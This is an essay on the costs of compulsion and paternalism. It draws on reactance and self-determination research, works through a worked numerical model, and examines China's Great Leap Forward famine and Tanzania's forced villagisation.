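Reactance occurs only if a person knows about the freedom and feels able to use it. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone whose freedom is restricted may do the forbidden thing, encourage others to do it, or turn against whoever imposed the restriction, and often finds the forbidden thing more attractive than before. One study it cites found that American students under 21 drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Good intentions don't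 necessarily prevent reactance, since even a favour can provoke it by putting the recipient under pressure to return the favour. But people who never thought they had a freedom shouldn't miss it, so a generation that grew up with compulsory seat belts should resent them less than the generation that had to start wearing them.

Reactance may also explain how distrust spreads to later offers. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactive spiral", in which someone who is still angry about one threat to his freedom becomes more sensitive to the next. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Vaccination policy reactance*. When they asked Germans to imagine compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, opponents of compulsion became less willing to have a voluntary flu shot. Distrust can outlast the anger, because someone officials have forced once may reasonably expect them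 to do it again. This harm is an effect of coercion, but it falls on other programmes, so an evaluation of the original one would miss it.

The theory has serious weaknesses. Brehm thought reactance could not be measured directly, and early researchers inferred it from the defiance it was supposed to explain. Questionnaires now measure it as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, object that neither is a motive to regain freedom, that such a motive is still largely assumed to exist, and that the theory has no general account of how the process works. The theory can also accommodate opposite results. Besides the spiral, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "decoy" effect, in which an earlier irritation lets people vent their anger and makes them more receptive to the next message.

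Much of the evidence also concerns persuasion, which people are free to ignore, rather than compulsion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that bossy language increased reactance with a correlation of 0.20, accounting for about 4% of the variation. People sometimes go along with a legal requirement. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (Albarracin, Jung and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans were more willing to have a vaccine when it was compulsory, including those most prone to reactance.

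People may come to approve of a restriction because they can't avoid it, in which case their approval is poor evidence that it did no harm. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports two small online studies in which people who read that a new driving restriction was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who read that it might still fail viewed it less favourably. This roughly fits a later theory of Brehm's, in which people try hardest when a goal is difficult but possible and give up when it is impossible. Laurin and colleagues suspected that people would find some restrictions too abhorrent to accept even if they were certain, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. They also suggested that citizens might accept a regime that looks permanent, then turn against it once they see similar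 regimes fall.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory deals more with what happens to people who comply. It distinguishes autonomous motivation, acting from interest or one's own values, from controlled motivation, acting because of rewards or pressure. Between these extremes, a person may act mainly to keep other people's approval, or may have accepted someone else's purpose as his own. *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, a 2024 review, explains that the type of motivation people have should depend on how well their circumstances meet basic needs, including autonomy and competence, and should affect how long they keep something up and how they feel while doing it.

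Autonomy in this sense is compatible with obeying the law. A driver who agrees with the speed limit can keep to it autonomously, while another slows down only for the cameras. *Coerced addiction treatment* similarly concludes that patients' motivation depends more on whether they feel coerced than on whether anyone has coerced them. The theory therefore predicts that compulsion will harm some people a great deal and others hardly at all. It also suggests lifting the rule as a test, to see who still follows it.

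Critics have questioned whether autonomy matters as much in collectivist cultures as in individualist ones. Ryan and Deci reply that a large body of evidence shows the needs are universal. According to *Time Alone*, which applies the theory to solitude and loneliness, researchers also find it hard to tell the intermediate kinds of motivation apart, and critics think the theory undervalues incentives for dull work. This last objection matters for public policy because governments need people to do dull tasks, such as filing tax returns.

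### Practice in deciding, and self-direction

Mill's claim that judgement weakens without use is also about effects, but psychologists offer only indirect support for it. The nearest thing in reactance theory is learned helplessness, in which people try to regain a freedom, fail, and come to feel that they have less control. This is discouragement, whereas Mill was describing a loss of skill. A man whose guardian has always handled his money may be content and still not know how to run a household. The loss should also depend on how much of life the planner takes over. A seat-belt law removes little practice in making decisions, and settling small questions by rule might leave people more attention for large ones.

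All five of these costs could in principle be zero. Imagine two women with the same kind of job and husband, equally healthy, capable and happy. The first chose her job and husband herself, while officials chose them for the second, so tactfully that she never resented it. If the second woman has lost something, it is self-direction, valued for its own sake.

Many people would say that she has lost something. A sceptic can reply that these people don't believe the example and suspect that a woman in her position would be unhappy sooner or later. That may explain part of the reaction, but probably not all of it, because many people would be disturbed to discover that officials had secretly arranged their own marriages, even if the marriages had turned out well. The loss presumably varies with the decision, and would be small for a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

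Self-determination theory uses language much like Mill's, but it doesn't settle this question. Deci and Ryan make claims about motivation and well-being. Evidence that closely controlled people flourish would count against those claims, but not against the claim about value.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers only to show how the harms from mistakes and compulsion combine. A mistake does 100 units of harm, and people left to themselves make it 30% of the time, so the average harm is 30. The planner makes it 20% of the time, but only 80% of people comply with him, and the rest keep choosing for themselves. The average harm from mistakes under the override is therefore 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22, which is 8 less than without it. If compulsion itself does an average of 12 units of harm per person, the override leaves people 4 units worse off on average.

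| Illustrative case | Gain from fewer mistakes | Cost of compulsion | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner errs 20% of the time | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Planner never errs | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| Planner never errs, compulsion costs more | 24 | 30 | −6 |

In general, the net result is 100*k*(*p* − *q*) − *c*, where *k* is the share who comply, *p* is how often people err, *q* is how often the planner errs and *c* is the cost of compulsion. If *c* is 12, the override does more good than harm only if the planner errs less than 15% of the time, which is less than half as often as the people he overrides. If *c* is above 24, the override does net harm at this rate of compliance, even if the planner never errs.

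The result also depends on who evades. The calculation assumes that evaders err as often as everyone else. If they instead know that the plan doesn't suit them and never err, the others must err 37.5% of the time to give the same average. The override then gains 14 and comes out 2 ahead. If the evaders are the people who most need help, and err 70% of the time, the others err only 20% of the time. The planner does no better, so the override gains nothing and comes out 12 behind.

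The override's net gain of 12 is relative to leaving people alone, but the planner could instead give advice and let people refuse it. If he never errs, everyone who takes his advice gains 30, and advice presumably causes little resentment. Advice would then do better than the override if more than 40% of people took it.

Finally, the 12 may include the loss of self-direction, which no evaluator records. If that loss is 7 and the other 5 is enforcement and resentment, an evaluator who counted only effects would find a gain of 3 and recommend the override, even though people who valued self-direction at 7 would be right to think themselves worse off.

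### When compulsion is worth its cost

The calculation assumes that the planner helps by correcting mistakes, but compulsion can also help people who aren't making any. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and each boat that limits its catch loses 3 but leaves fish worth 1 to every boat, itself included. A skipper who holds back alone ends up 2 worse off, so nobody does. If all ten hold back, each is 7 better off. An enforced limit solves this collective-action problem even if the planner knows nothing that the skippers don't, and it is worthwhile if the compulsion itself harms each skipper by less than 7.

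Compulsion may also do less harm in such cases, because the rule that binds each skipper protects him from the others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that in some experiments on shared projects, players paid to fine those who contributed nothing, and the fines strengthened other people's willingness to cooperate instead of crowding it out. Fellow members imposed these penalties, so the result supports rules that a group enforces on itself more than rules from a distant ministry.

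A temporary rule might also establish a habit that people keep up after it ends. If most households will sort their rubbish once most of their neighbours do, a few years of enforcement could be enough. Bowles conceded in an interview with Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can sometimes push a society past such a tipping point, though with drawbacks.

Some people want restrictions on their own future choices, such as a gambler who asks a casino to turn him away. This is a good argument for offering such restrictions, but a weaker one for imposing them on people who haven't asked. Sprengholz and colleagues found that supporters of compulsory vaccination resented a voluntary policy more than a compulsory one. They may have wanted a rule for themselves or, just as plausibly, for their neighbours.

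Compulsion itself should do little harm when a rule takes away little that people want. *Reactance revisited*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, found that a mandate provoked less reactance the more people had already intended to get vaccinated. In the first of Laurin and colleagues' studies, infrequent drivers didn't react to the proposed driving restriction either way. Sprengholz and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for a rule also reduces reactance. Researchers in Munich and Vienna, whose study Becker (2025) summarises, concluded that many people soon stop resisting measures such as smoking bans once the measures come into force.

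Some of these conditions conflict with other safeguards. If nearly everyone would have followed a rule anyway, imposing it does little harm through coercion, but it can't do much good either, unless the few who refuse do a lot of harm. And if people resent a rule less when it is certain and permanent, a planner could lower *c* by ruling out exit and repeal. If the plan was wrong, he would hear fewer complaints and see nobody leave, so the mistake would probably last longer.

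## One famine, several explanations: China's Great Leap Forward

In the autumn of 1958 the Chinese government took away any right peasants still had to leave their collectives. Officials who questioned its plans were already losing their posts. The famine that followed lasted until 1961 and probably killed more people than any other in history. Different scholars have blamed ideology, careerism, ignorance and coercion, often using the same provincial statistics, and they disagree partly because they are explaining different things.

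### The Great Leap and its aims

In 1953 the state made itself the only legal buyer and seller of grain, and between 1955 and 1957 it moved 96% of peasants into collectives. The Great Leap Forward began on 1 January 1958, when the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called on China to catch up with Britain in fifteen years. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Those who stayed joined huge people's communes and ate in communal dining halls.

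Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which they called sputniks. The highest wheat yield claimed rose from about 15 tonnes a hectare in early June 1958 to about 64 in September, and Guangdong province claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*). China's real average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes a hectare. The leaders in Beijing began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus. Mao Zedong proposed growing grain on only a third of the sown land, and in 1959 the area sown with grain fell by nearly 10%.

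The table's output figures come from Lin and Yang's *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, and the rest of the table comes from Fan and colleagues.

| Year | Grain output (million tonnes) | Excess deaths (millions) | Grain trade (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 200 | up to 1 | 2.9 exported |
| 1959 | 170 | 4.1 | 4.2 exported |
| 1960 | 144 | 10.1 | 2.7 exported |
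| 1961 | 148 | about 2 | 5.8 imported |

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal years, so the total depends on what the researcher counts as normal. Fan and colleagues compare each year with the average for 1955–57 and get about 17 million. Kung and Zhou (2020) give 30 million, or about 5% of the population, and Meng, Qian and Yared report a range of 16.5 to 45 million.

The Leap was not obviously benevolent. Mao wanted a richer and stronger China, and the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* describes the campaign as the intended climax of his programme for a Communist paradise. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), a study of grain procurement, refers to the "well-intended policies of a dictator". But Mao intended the peasants to bear the burden. In a 1955 speech he called for large mechanised farms, arguing that industry needed more and more grain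 and raw materials. At best this was benevolence towards the nation, or towards the peasants' children.

Some historians think that Beijing knew people were starving and carried on anyway. Fan and colleagues reply that the peasants were Mao's power base, that the famine cost him much of his authority, and that he reversed most of his policies once he accepted that it was happening. The first two points show only that he had selfish reasons to avoid a famine. I think the cut in grain land is better evidence than any of these against the view that Beijing knew. A leader who knew that grain was short would have had no reason to sow less, even if he cared nothing for peasants, because he would still have needed grain for the cities and for export. Mao probably believed that the countryside had plenty. The Leap therefore failed by his own goals, which needs explaining even if he cared little about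 the peasants.

### Why the harvests collapsed

The economist Amartya Sen showed that people starve when they can't get food, which can happen even when there is as much food as usual. Lin and Yang complain that writers on the Leap kept confusing a poor harvest with a famine, treating a cause of the fall in output as a cause of the deaths.

*The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), the best-known study of output, attributes 61% of the fall in grain output to two policies: diverting labour and other resources from farming to industry, and taking too much grain from the peasants. An earlier version, *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001), explains that the diversion reduced the harvest directly, while taking too much grain reduced the next harvest because underfed people can't do a full day's work in the fields.

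An and colleagues combined published provincial statistics with a survey that drew on local archives and agricultural experts. They estimated how much output depended on the peasants' food supply, the diversion of resources, the weather, communal dining, the size of the collectives and the right to leave. In the 2001 version, excessive procurement accounted for 51.7% of the fall in output, diversion for 28.6%, communal dining for 17.5% and weather for 16.2%, while greater use of modern inputs offset 15.8%. Procurement and diversion together accounted for over 80% of the fall in that version but 61% in the 2005 one, which suggests that the exact shares depend a good deal on the estimation method.

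Lin and Yang question the Chinese government's longtime claim that the weather was mostly to blame for the famine. Natural disasters hit about 15% of the sown area in 1959–61, twice the share of the previous three years, but they still hit 13% in 1962 and 1963, when output was recovering.

Li and Yang trace the two policies to a wishful expectation that collective farming would greatly raise productivity. In their model, an impatient planner who believes this moves workers into industry and raises the grain quotas, because he expects the remaining peasants to produce more than enough. The model shows that this belief would have been sufficient to produce the policies, but not that Mao held it. The 61% is an estimate of the damage the policies did. It would be the same if he had adopted them out of pure cynicism, so it doesn't measure ideology's share of the blame.

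The better evidence for ideology is historical. Mao's expectation had some basis at first, since output had grown between 1953 and 1957 while the collectives spread. But Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, argued for a slower pace. At a series of conferences in 1958, Mao attacked them for "rightist conservatism" until they confessed their mistakes, and several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. Mao received warnings and treated them as disloyalty, which is close to what the ideology diagnosis predicts.

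### The right to leave

In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, Lin (1990) blames the fall in productivity on coercion, specifically farmers' loss of the right to leave their collectives. He presents the argument as a game, which is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose four households farm together and share the harvest equally. Farm work is hard to supervise, so the shares can't depend on who did what. Each household that works hard adds 12 units to the harvest, but the effort is worthwhile only if the household gets back more than 7. It gets back only 3, so in a single season it does better to shirk, whatever the others do.

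| Situation | Each hard worker gets | Each shirker gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four work hard | 5 | – |
| One household shirks | 2 | 9 |
| All four shirk | – | 0 |
| Each household farms alone | 3 | – |

Now suppose the households farm together year after year and are free to leave. If one shirks, the other three get 2 each, less than they would get alone, so they take their land and go. The shirker gained 4 in the first year, but now it gets 3 a year instead of 5, so by the end of the third year it has lost that gain. Unless a household cares very little about the future, it will work hard from the start without supervision. Lin calls this a self-enforcing contract.

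When the government forbids anyone to leave, a shirker no longer has to fear that the others will go. The hard workers are stuck with a payoff of 2 and would get more by shirking too. Soon everyone shirks and gets nothing. Lin thought productivity collapsed because the ban on leaving had turned a repeated game into a one-time game.

The timing fits this explanation. Estimates of productivity (output for a given amount of land, labour and other inputs) drop suddenly in 1959 and stay low until the late 1970s, when China began to dismantle the collectives. Lin and Yang argue that the slow recovery counts against a rival theory, that the communes were too big. The government soon handed the management of farming back to much smaller production teams, yet productivity stayed low. They also cite estimates that the return to household farming raised productivity by 20% or 32%.

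However, that return let households keep their own harvest, which is much more than a right to leave a collective. Its effect on agricultural growth is also disputed. Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, describe a reanalysis in which the effect disappears when the reform is required to precede the growth. Their own estimate, which uses bad weather in earlier years to predict where the reform spread, is positive and larger than the usual ones.

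Several economists criticized Lin's theory in a 1993 symposium. Xiao-yuan Dong and Gregory Dow questioned whether exit rights reduce shirking even in theory. Roughly, the problem is that households that can't leave still meet again every season, so they can punish a shirker by shirking themselves from then on. In the example, the shirker would then lose 5 a year, instead of the 2 it would lose if the others left. A closed collective might therefore be better disciplined than an open one. Lin needs to explain why this threat would fail. Perhaps neighbours would soon forgive each other and go back to work, but the threat to leave has a similar weakness, because neighbours who had split up might be tempted to get back together. Bentley MacLeod argued that members may even need to lose something by leaving, because otherwise they can shirk, take their share and quit.

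Sun and Chen report that James Kung, in his objection to Lin's theory, found scant evidence that peasants had a real right to leave before 1958. If they had already lost that right when they joined the collectives of 1955–57, Lin's theory implies that productivity should have collapsed in 1957, but the harvest that year was normal. Kung and Louis Putterman later suggested that this may be because households were still running much of the farm work themselves in 1957. That would reconcile the normal harvest with the idea that collective work destroys effort, but it wouldn't justify the special role Lin gives to the right to leave.

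An and colleagues tested the loss of the exit right alongside the other causes and found that it played a minor part. This is weaker evidence against Lin than it looks, because communes spread across the whole country in a single autumn, and comparing provinces can reveal little about a change that reached nearly all of them at once. The timing also weakens Lin's evidence, because communes, dining halls, inflated yield reports and the rush into industry all arrived within about a year, and any of them could have caused a drop in productivity in 1959.

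Li (2011), in *Efficiency of Agriculture Collectivization*, accepts that peasants worked less but rejects Lin's explanation. Li argues that state control of prices and production plans gave them little reason to work hard, so their laziness was rational. This explanation also involves compulsion, but of a different form, since the state enforced the prices and plans.

### Animals killed before the handover

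The evidence that coercion did harm is better for the period before the Leap. In *There Will Be Killing*, Chen and Lan (2016) studied the collectivisation of 1955–57, when peasants had to give up their land for nothing and sell their draft animals to the collective. The collective paid a low price in instalments over three to five years. Peasants often received only a third or a fifth of it at first and had good reason to doubt that the rest would come. Many killed their animals instead and kept the meat and hide.

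Chen and Lan collected yearly counts of draft animals from 1,600 counties and compared the counties that began collectivising in 1955 with those that began in 1956. They estimate that collectivisation reduced the number of draft animals in the country by 12% to 15%, or 7.4 to 9.5 million, and lowered grain output by 7%. The losses came immediately, which rules out slow neglect of shared animals as the cause. They were heavier where larger collectives meant that each owner could expect a smaller share of what his animal produced, and where more peasants owned property worth protecting.

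The counties didn't choose their dates at random. Many of those that waited until after the 1956 harvest were in the south, which the Communists had captured later. But animal numbers had followed the same trend in both groups until then, so the comparison is fairly convincing. The government saw the slaughter coming and banned deliberate killing, but it couldn't stop it because a peasant could always say that his ox had been old or sick.

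This was a very wasteful form of evasion, and it could have happened even if Beijing had been well informed. It doesn't explain the famine, which came two years after a normal harvest and was far worse. Chen and Lan instead link the famine to the collectives, arguing that they gave the state the control over the harvest it needed to take so much grain in 1959.

### Who starved

Even in 1960 China probably had enough food to prevent most of the deaths. Explaining them means explaining who got the food.

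Lin and Yang studied death rates in 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. City residents had a legal right to a ration, while peasants had to deliver fixed quotas and live on what was left. They used the rural share of a province's population to measure this bias towards cities, and found that both the bias and the fall in grain output raised death rates. The measure is crude because rural provinces differ from urban ones in many other ways.

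Liu's *集权体制下的国家、集体与农民*, a Chinese study of the famine, describes Gene Chang and James Wen's argument that communal dining was the real cause. The communes had collected the peasants' stored grain and let everyone eat freely, so people ate too much, and hunger set in by the end of 1958. Lin and Yang think this analysis is seriously flawed. The dining halls probably did waste food, but waste can't explain why deaths peaked two years later.

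Oddly, deaths were highest in some of the provinces that normally grew the most grain per head, such as Sichuan, Henan and Anhui. Meng and colleagues attribute this to inflexible grain quotas. Suppose province A expects to harvest 300 kilograms a head and province B 200. The state plans to leave every peasant 150, so it sets quotas of 150 in A and 50 in B. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 240 and 160, but the quotas stay the same. Peasants in A keep 90 kilograms and those in B keep 110. If a person needs 100 to survive, people starve in A, which grew more grain, even though the grain left in the two provinces is just enough to feed everyone.

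Officials' careers also mattered. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternates, who were one rank below. Alternates had more reason to impress Beijing, because promotion to full member brought far more power and privilege, while full members had little hope of rising to the Politburo. Provinces run by alternates took about 3% more excess grain and had about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that rank alone explains 16.83% of the excess death rate.

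They conclude that differences between provinces reflected career incentives and not, as others had assumed, ideology or personality. This only partly contradicts Li and Yang, because Mao's beliefs affected every province and a comparison between provinces can't measure that shared effect. It also can't measure the full effect of ambition, because full members had careers to lose too. The 16.83% is the effect of having somewhat more to gain than a colleague, and the total effect of career incentives may have been much larger.

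Alternates may also have been a different sort of person, perhaps younger or more zealous. *The Emperor Strikes Back* addresses this with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, who should otherwise be much alike. It too concludes that career incentives can turn a dictator's well-meant policies into a disaster.

Pressure from above did harm more directly. In 1958 the central government gave most counties grain-yield targets, which varied by location but were unrealistically high everywhere. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2022) compared nearby counties with different targets and found that the targets led to excessive procurement and then to famine. Because Beijing set the targets before any local official had decided how much to exaggerate, this finding suggests that the centre's optimism produced some of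 the false reports that later seemed to confirm it.

### Why relief took two years

Fan and colleagues ask the narrower question of why the government sent no systematic relief until 1961, when more than 14 million people had already died by the end of 1960. The government had the means to help, since state granaries held 16.5 million tonnes of grain in 1960 and China exported another 6.87 million tonnes in 1959 and 1960. At 200 kilograms per person, the exports alone would have fed 34 million people for a year.

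They argue that Beijing didn't know about the famine. They couldn't observe what officials knew, so they inferred it from how officials distributed grain. Beijing decided how much each province sent to the rest of the country. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages, and after 1958 Beijing couldn't easily see those amounts. If both levels of government knew about the famine, both should have moved grain towards the worst-hit places.

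Fan and colleagues used provincial data from 1954 to 1966 and four measures of the famine's severity, including deaths of young children from a 1988 survey of women. By 1959 or earlier, provincial officials were selling back more grain in the worst-hit provinces. The central government didn't begin taking less grain from those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine but the central government did not.

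The method can't fully separate Beijing not knowing about the hunger from Beijing not caring. Beijing might have heard about it and put the cities and factories first, while provincial officials had to live among the hungry. Grain exports paid for imports, including industrial equipment, so they don't prove that anyone thought there was a surplus. The harder-hit provinces might also have sold back more grain only because they had taken more. The study is a preliminary draft, and I find it more convincing alongside the cut in grain land than on its own.

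Fan and colleagues also make a good case against the theory that quotas were inflexible. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests fell generally had to hand over less grain. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, Hubei's procurement fell from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes, and the province, which usually sent grain elsewhere, received 0.45 million tonnes instead. The same system adjusted when Beijing knew about a bad harvest. But the two explanations are fairly similar, since a government that can't find out the size of this year's harvest has little choice but to rely on earlier ones.

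The central government was partly responsible for its own ignorance. When it closed the private grain markets, it eliminated market prices, which would have risen sharply as food ran short. The press celebrated "sputniks", the name given to claims of record output. When leaders toured the countryside, local officials staged what they saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices and depended on bureaus that local governments controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised the provincial bureaus to report whatever would please their leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

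Force also hid the famine. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders punished peasants who didn't meet their quotas. They also stopped refugees from leaving, which trapped them where the food had run out and kept the news from reaching the central government. Mao didn't learn of it until 24 October 1960. These effects of losing the exit right are unrelated to Lin's game.

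Officials also hid the famine because they feared for their careers. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao to criticise the Leap and the false reports, and Mao purged him, which showed provincial officials the risk of speaking up. A few did report shortages that year, and Beijing told them to find their own solutions. Some months later they replied that everything was under control, although the famine had got worse.

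This resembles Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which the superior knows that his subordinates flatter him and discounts what they say. Beijing also discounted the reports it received, but by far too little. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real figure was 200 million. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures had overstated their output, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to over 300% in Shandong. A sceptical reader of such reports needed an independent idea of how large a harvest was possible. Mao grew up in a peasant family and should have had one, but Fan and colleagues suspect that wishful thinking got in the way.

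### Removing one cause at a time

The counterfactual test can draw on some real comparisons here, though none of them is clean.

One explanation is that China's leaders did not know how severe the famine was. By early 1961 Mao trusted the official reports so little that he had asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. His deputy Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his home province of Hunan and came back convinced of the famine's severity. The government then cut procurement, imported grain and sent millions of workers back to their farms. Deaths fell from about 10 million to about 2 million, although peasants had less grain left to live on in 1961 than in any year since 1958. If the same relief had started a year earlier and worked as well, it might have saved some 8 million people. Better information in 1959 would have come too late to prevent the first bad harvest,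 because the workers had already left the farms and the fields were already sown.

But information alone wasn't enough. Peng had told Mao about the inflated yields, and it ended Peng's career. His letter didn't mention famine, so perhaps a report of mass death would have had more effect. In 1961 the facts reached Mao from people he trusted, after two years of disaster, so the evidence from that year doesn't show that he would have believed the same facts in the summer of 1959.

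If officials had been able to report honestly without risking their posts, the centre would have heard about the famine much sooner, and ambitious provincial leaders would have taken less grain. I think this would have saved a great many lives, probably more than Kung and Chen's 16.83% suggests. But this change is hard to imagine on its own. Officials were afraid because Mao had punished people for doubting the Leap, so most of the fear would have gone if he had been willing to listen.

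Removing the ideology seems to make the biggest difference. Before 1958 China already had compulsory procurement, a state monopoly on grain and officials who wanted promotion. When serious floods came in 1954 and 1956, the government reduced the affected provinces' quotas and sent them grain. Mao's certainty that a great leap was possible, and the purges that protected it, were mostly what changed in 1958. If he had accepted Zhou and Chen's slower pace, there would have been no rush of labour into industry, no reason to sow less grain and much less demand for miraculous harvests. Local officials might still have exaggerated, but by amounts that a normal harvest could absorb.

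If peasants had been free to keep their grain, however, the famine would hardly have happened either, whatever Mao believed. Villagers don't voluntarily sell the food they need to survive. So ideology and coercion were each close to necessary. That makes the famine an extreme case of *j*, the joint loss from error and compulsion, but weak evidence about *c*, the loss from compulsion alone.

The slaughter of draft animals comes closer to measuring *c*, since it required no false belief about yields. But the peasants were reacting to bad terms as well as to compulsion. They had to hand over an ox for a fraction of its value, on credit, to a buyer they didn't trust. If the government had forced them to sell but paid the full price at once, it might have got most of the animals alive.

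## What archives show about planners' knowledge and motives

Fan and colleagues had to use where the Chinese government sent grain to infer what it knew about the famine. Historians of Tanzania's forced resettlement have more evidence, including presidential circulars, party newspapers and interviews with people who lived through it.

### Tanzania's villages

When mainland Tanzania became independent in 1961, most of its people farmed from scattered hamlets. Its first president, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to live in villages. In a passage DeLong quotes from James Scott's book, Nyerere said that without villages farmers couldn't use tractors, and the country could never supply every isolated homestead with a school, a hospital, clean water or electricity. He was probably sincere. Spalding (1996) notes in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa* that people at home and abroad revered him for his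 integrity and devotion to his people, although many of his policies failed.

In 1967 Julius Nyerere made villages the centre of *ujamaa*, or "familyhood", his version of African socialism. Villagers would farm together and rely on their own work instead of waiting for the government. At first he only asked people to join. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal 2012) dates the change to compulsion to 1973. *State-Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues 2022) dates it to the end of 1969, when the government set 1976 as the target for moving the whole rural population and left district officials to work out how. Both dates are defensible because officials increased their use of force gradually. By the end of 1976 over 80% of rural people lived in registered villages. *Sovereignty, Socialism and Development in Postcolonial Tanzania* (Burton 2016), a review of four books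 on the period, reports estimates of eight to thirteen million people affected.

The voluntary phase was never entirely voluntary. Lal describes a 1968 presidential order that let village committees punish "idlers" who stayed away from communal work on roads, wells and schools. The party's newspaper reported it under the headline "Power to peasants". The government also had a financial interest in this work. A minister had announced the year before that people's efforts had saved it a huge sum. Nyerere thought it might sometimes be necessary to make farmers grow a particular crop "until they realize that this brings them a more secure living".

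In the compulsory phase, officials forced people off their plots, and some homes were burned down so that people couldn't go back. Many of the new sites were bad for farming. In Scott's account, officials moved peasants to poor soil on high ground, or to roadsides where they didn't know the land. Crowding spread cholera and livestock diseases. Most people moved less than eight kilometres, but a field eight kilometres away is nearly two hours' walk, and somebody has to guard it against pests. Scott thinks the damage would have been worse under a stronger state, because peasants limited it by running away, smuggling and stalling.

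The usual evidence on output comes from the scholar Mahmood Mamdani, cited in African Arguments' *Tanzania*. Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of maize in 1970 but imported 300,000 tons in 1974, and by 1975 food production per head had fallen back to its 1960 level. Mamdani blames compulsion, but the figures alone don't show that. The maize figures compare two single years, and by Lal's dating compulsion had barely begun by 1974. There was also a drought in the early 1970s, and drought relief helped bring people into the villages, so the most heavily resettled places may have had bad harvests anyway.

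Carlitz and colleagues summarise a better study, Philip Osafo-Kwaako's 2012 thesis, which found that areas with more resettlement went on to have more schooling and better public services but lower consumption. Nyerere had wanted the schools, but he had also expected villages to raise the standard of living.

He also wanted to unite a country of more than 120 ethnic groups, and here he seems to have succeeded. Carlitz and colleagues compared people who were at primary school during the programme with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less resettlement. About two decades after the programme ended, those who had been at primary school during it in heavily resettled districts identified more with Tanzania and less with their ethnic group, and the men were more likely to marry outside it. But the same people were also more willing to accept one-party rule and less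 inclined to hold the government to account.

These children's loyalty is weak evidence against the idea that compulsion always leaves lasting resentment, because they had studied a political curriculum designed to make them loyal. Their loyalty is also little guide to how their parents felt. Mozambique and Ethiopia forced people into villages too, and Carlitz and colleagues link both programmes to intense conflict.

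### Voluntary and compulsory villages compared

The best-documented voluntary villages belonged to the Ruvuma Development Association, which Leander Schneider studied in *Government of Development* (2014), one of the books Burton reviews. The association's members joined freely, made decisions democratically and needed little money or direction from the state. Their living standards rose quickly, and their villages became the model for ujamaa. *Rereading Ujamaa, rethinking freedom*, a 2025 article, similarly finds that popular experiments of the 1960s inspired Nyerere, who tried to spread them before the state restricted them. In 1969 members of the ruling party's central committee closed the Ruvuma association because officials felt its independence undermined the party's leading role in development.

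What looked like the same plan worked when people chose it and failed when officials imposed it, but compulsion wasn't the only difference. Ruvuma's volunteers were probably keener on communal life than the average farmer, and better suited to it. They ran their own villages, while many later villagers had to live on sites that officials had picked badly and in a hurry. The compulsory programme was also far larger and coincided with a drought. In the earlier formula, *E* and *C* rose together, so the comparison can't isolate *c*, the harm from compulsion under a sound plan. Isolating it would require a village on good land, run by its members, that people had been forced to join.

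The association's closure is more informative than its success, because ignorance can't explain why the party shut down a working example of what it said it wanted.

Myers (2025), in *Hayek Against Ujamaa*, blames the turn to force on the planners' disregard for dispersed local knowledge. Scott partly agrees, saying officials insisted that only they had useful knowledge, but he thinks they also wanted control, and that villages made people "better objects of political control". As early as 1970, the Tanzanian writer Issa Shivji took a more cynical view, arguing that Nyerere's socialism gave the bureaucracy an economic base of its own (Harris, *Beyond Arusha*).

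Schneider thinks officials believed in development and in their own expertise. He doesn't think they acted for money. The Arusha Declaration, Nyerere's 1967 statement of ujamaa, barred them from having second incomes, even rent from a second home. Nyerere's own speeches portrayed peasants as backward and experts as modern, so Schneider also rejects the common view that overzealous subordinates spoiled a gentle president's plan. He thinks the plans officials drew up were mostly useless, but that drawing them up helped convince officials they had a right to run peasants' lives.

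The ban on second incomes is weaker evidence than Schneider needs, because officials may not have obeyed it and people can gain rank and power from a policy as well as money. Schneider's own archival work shows that mid-level officials, under pressure from above for quick results, mostly tried to get as many people as possible into villages. Some set up sham villages, much as Chinese officials had staged what their leaders saw.

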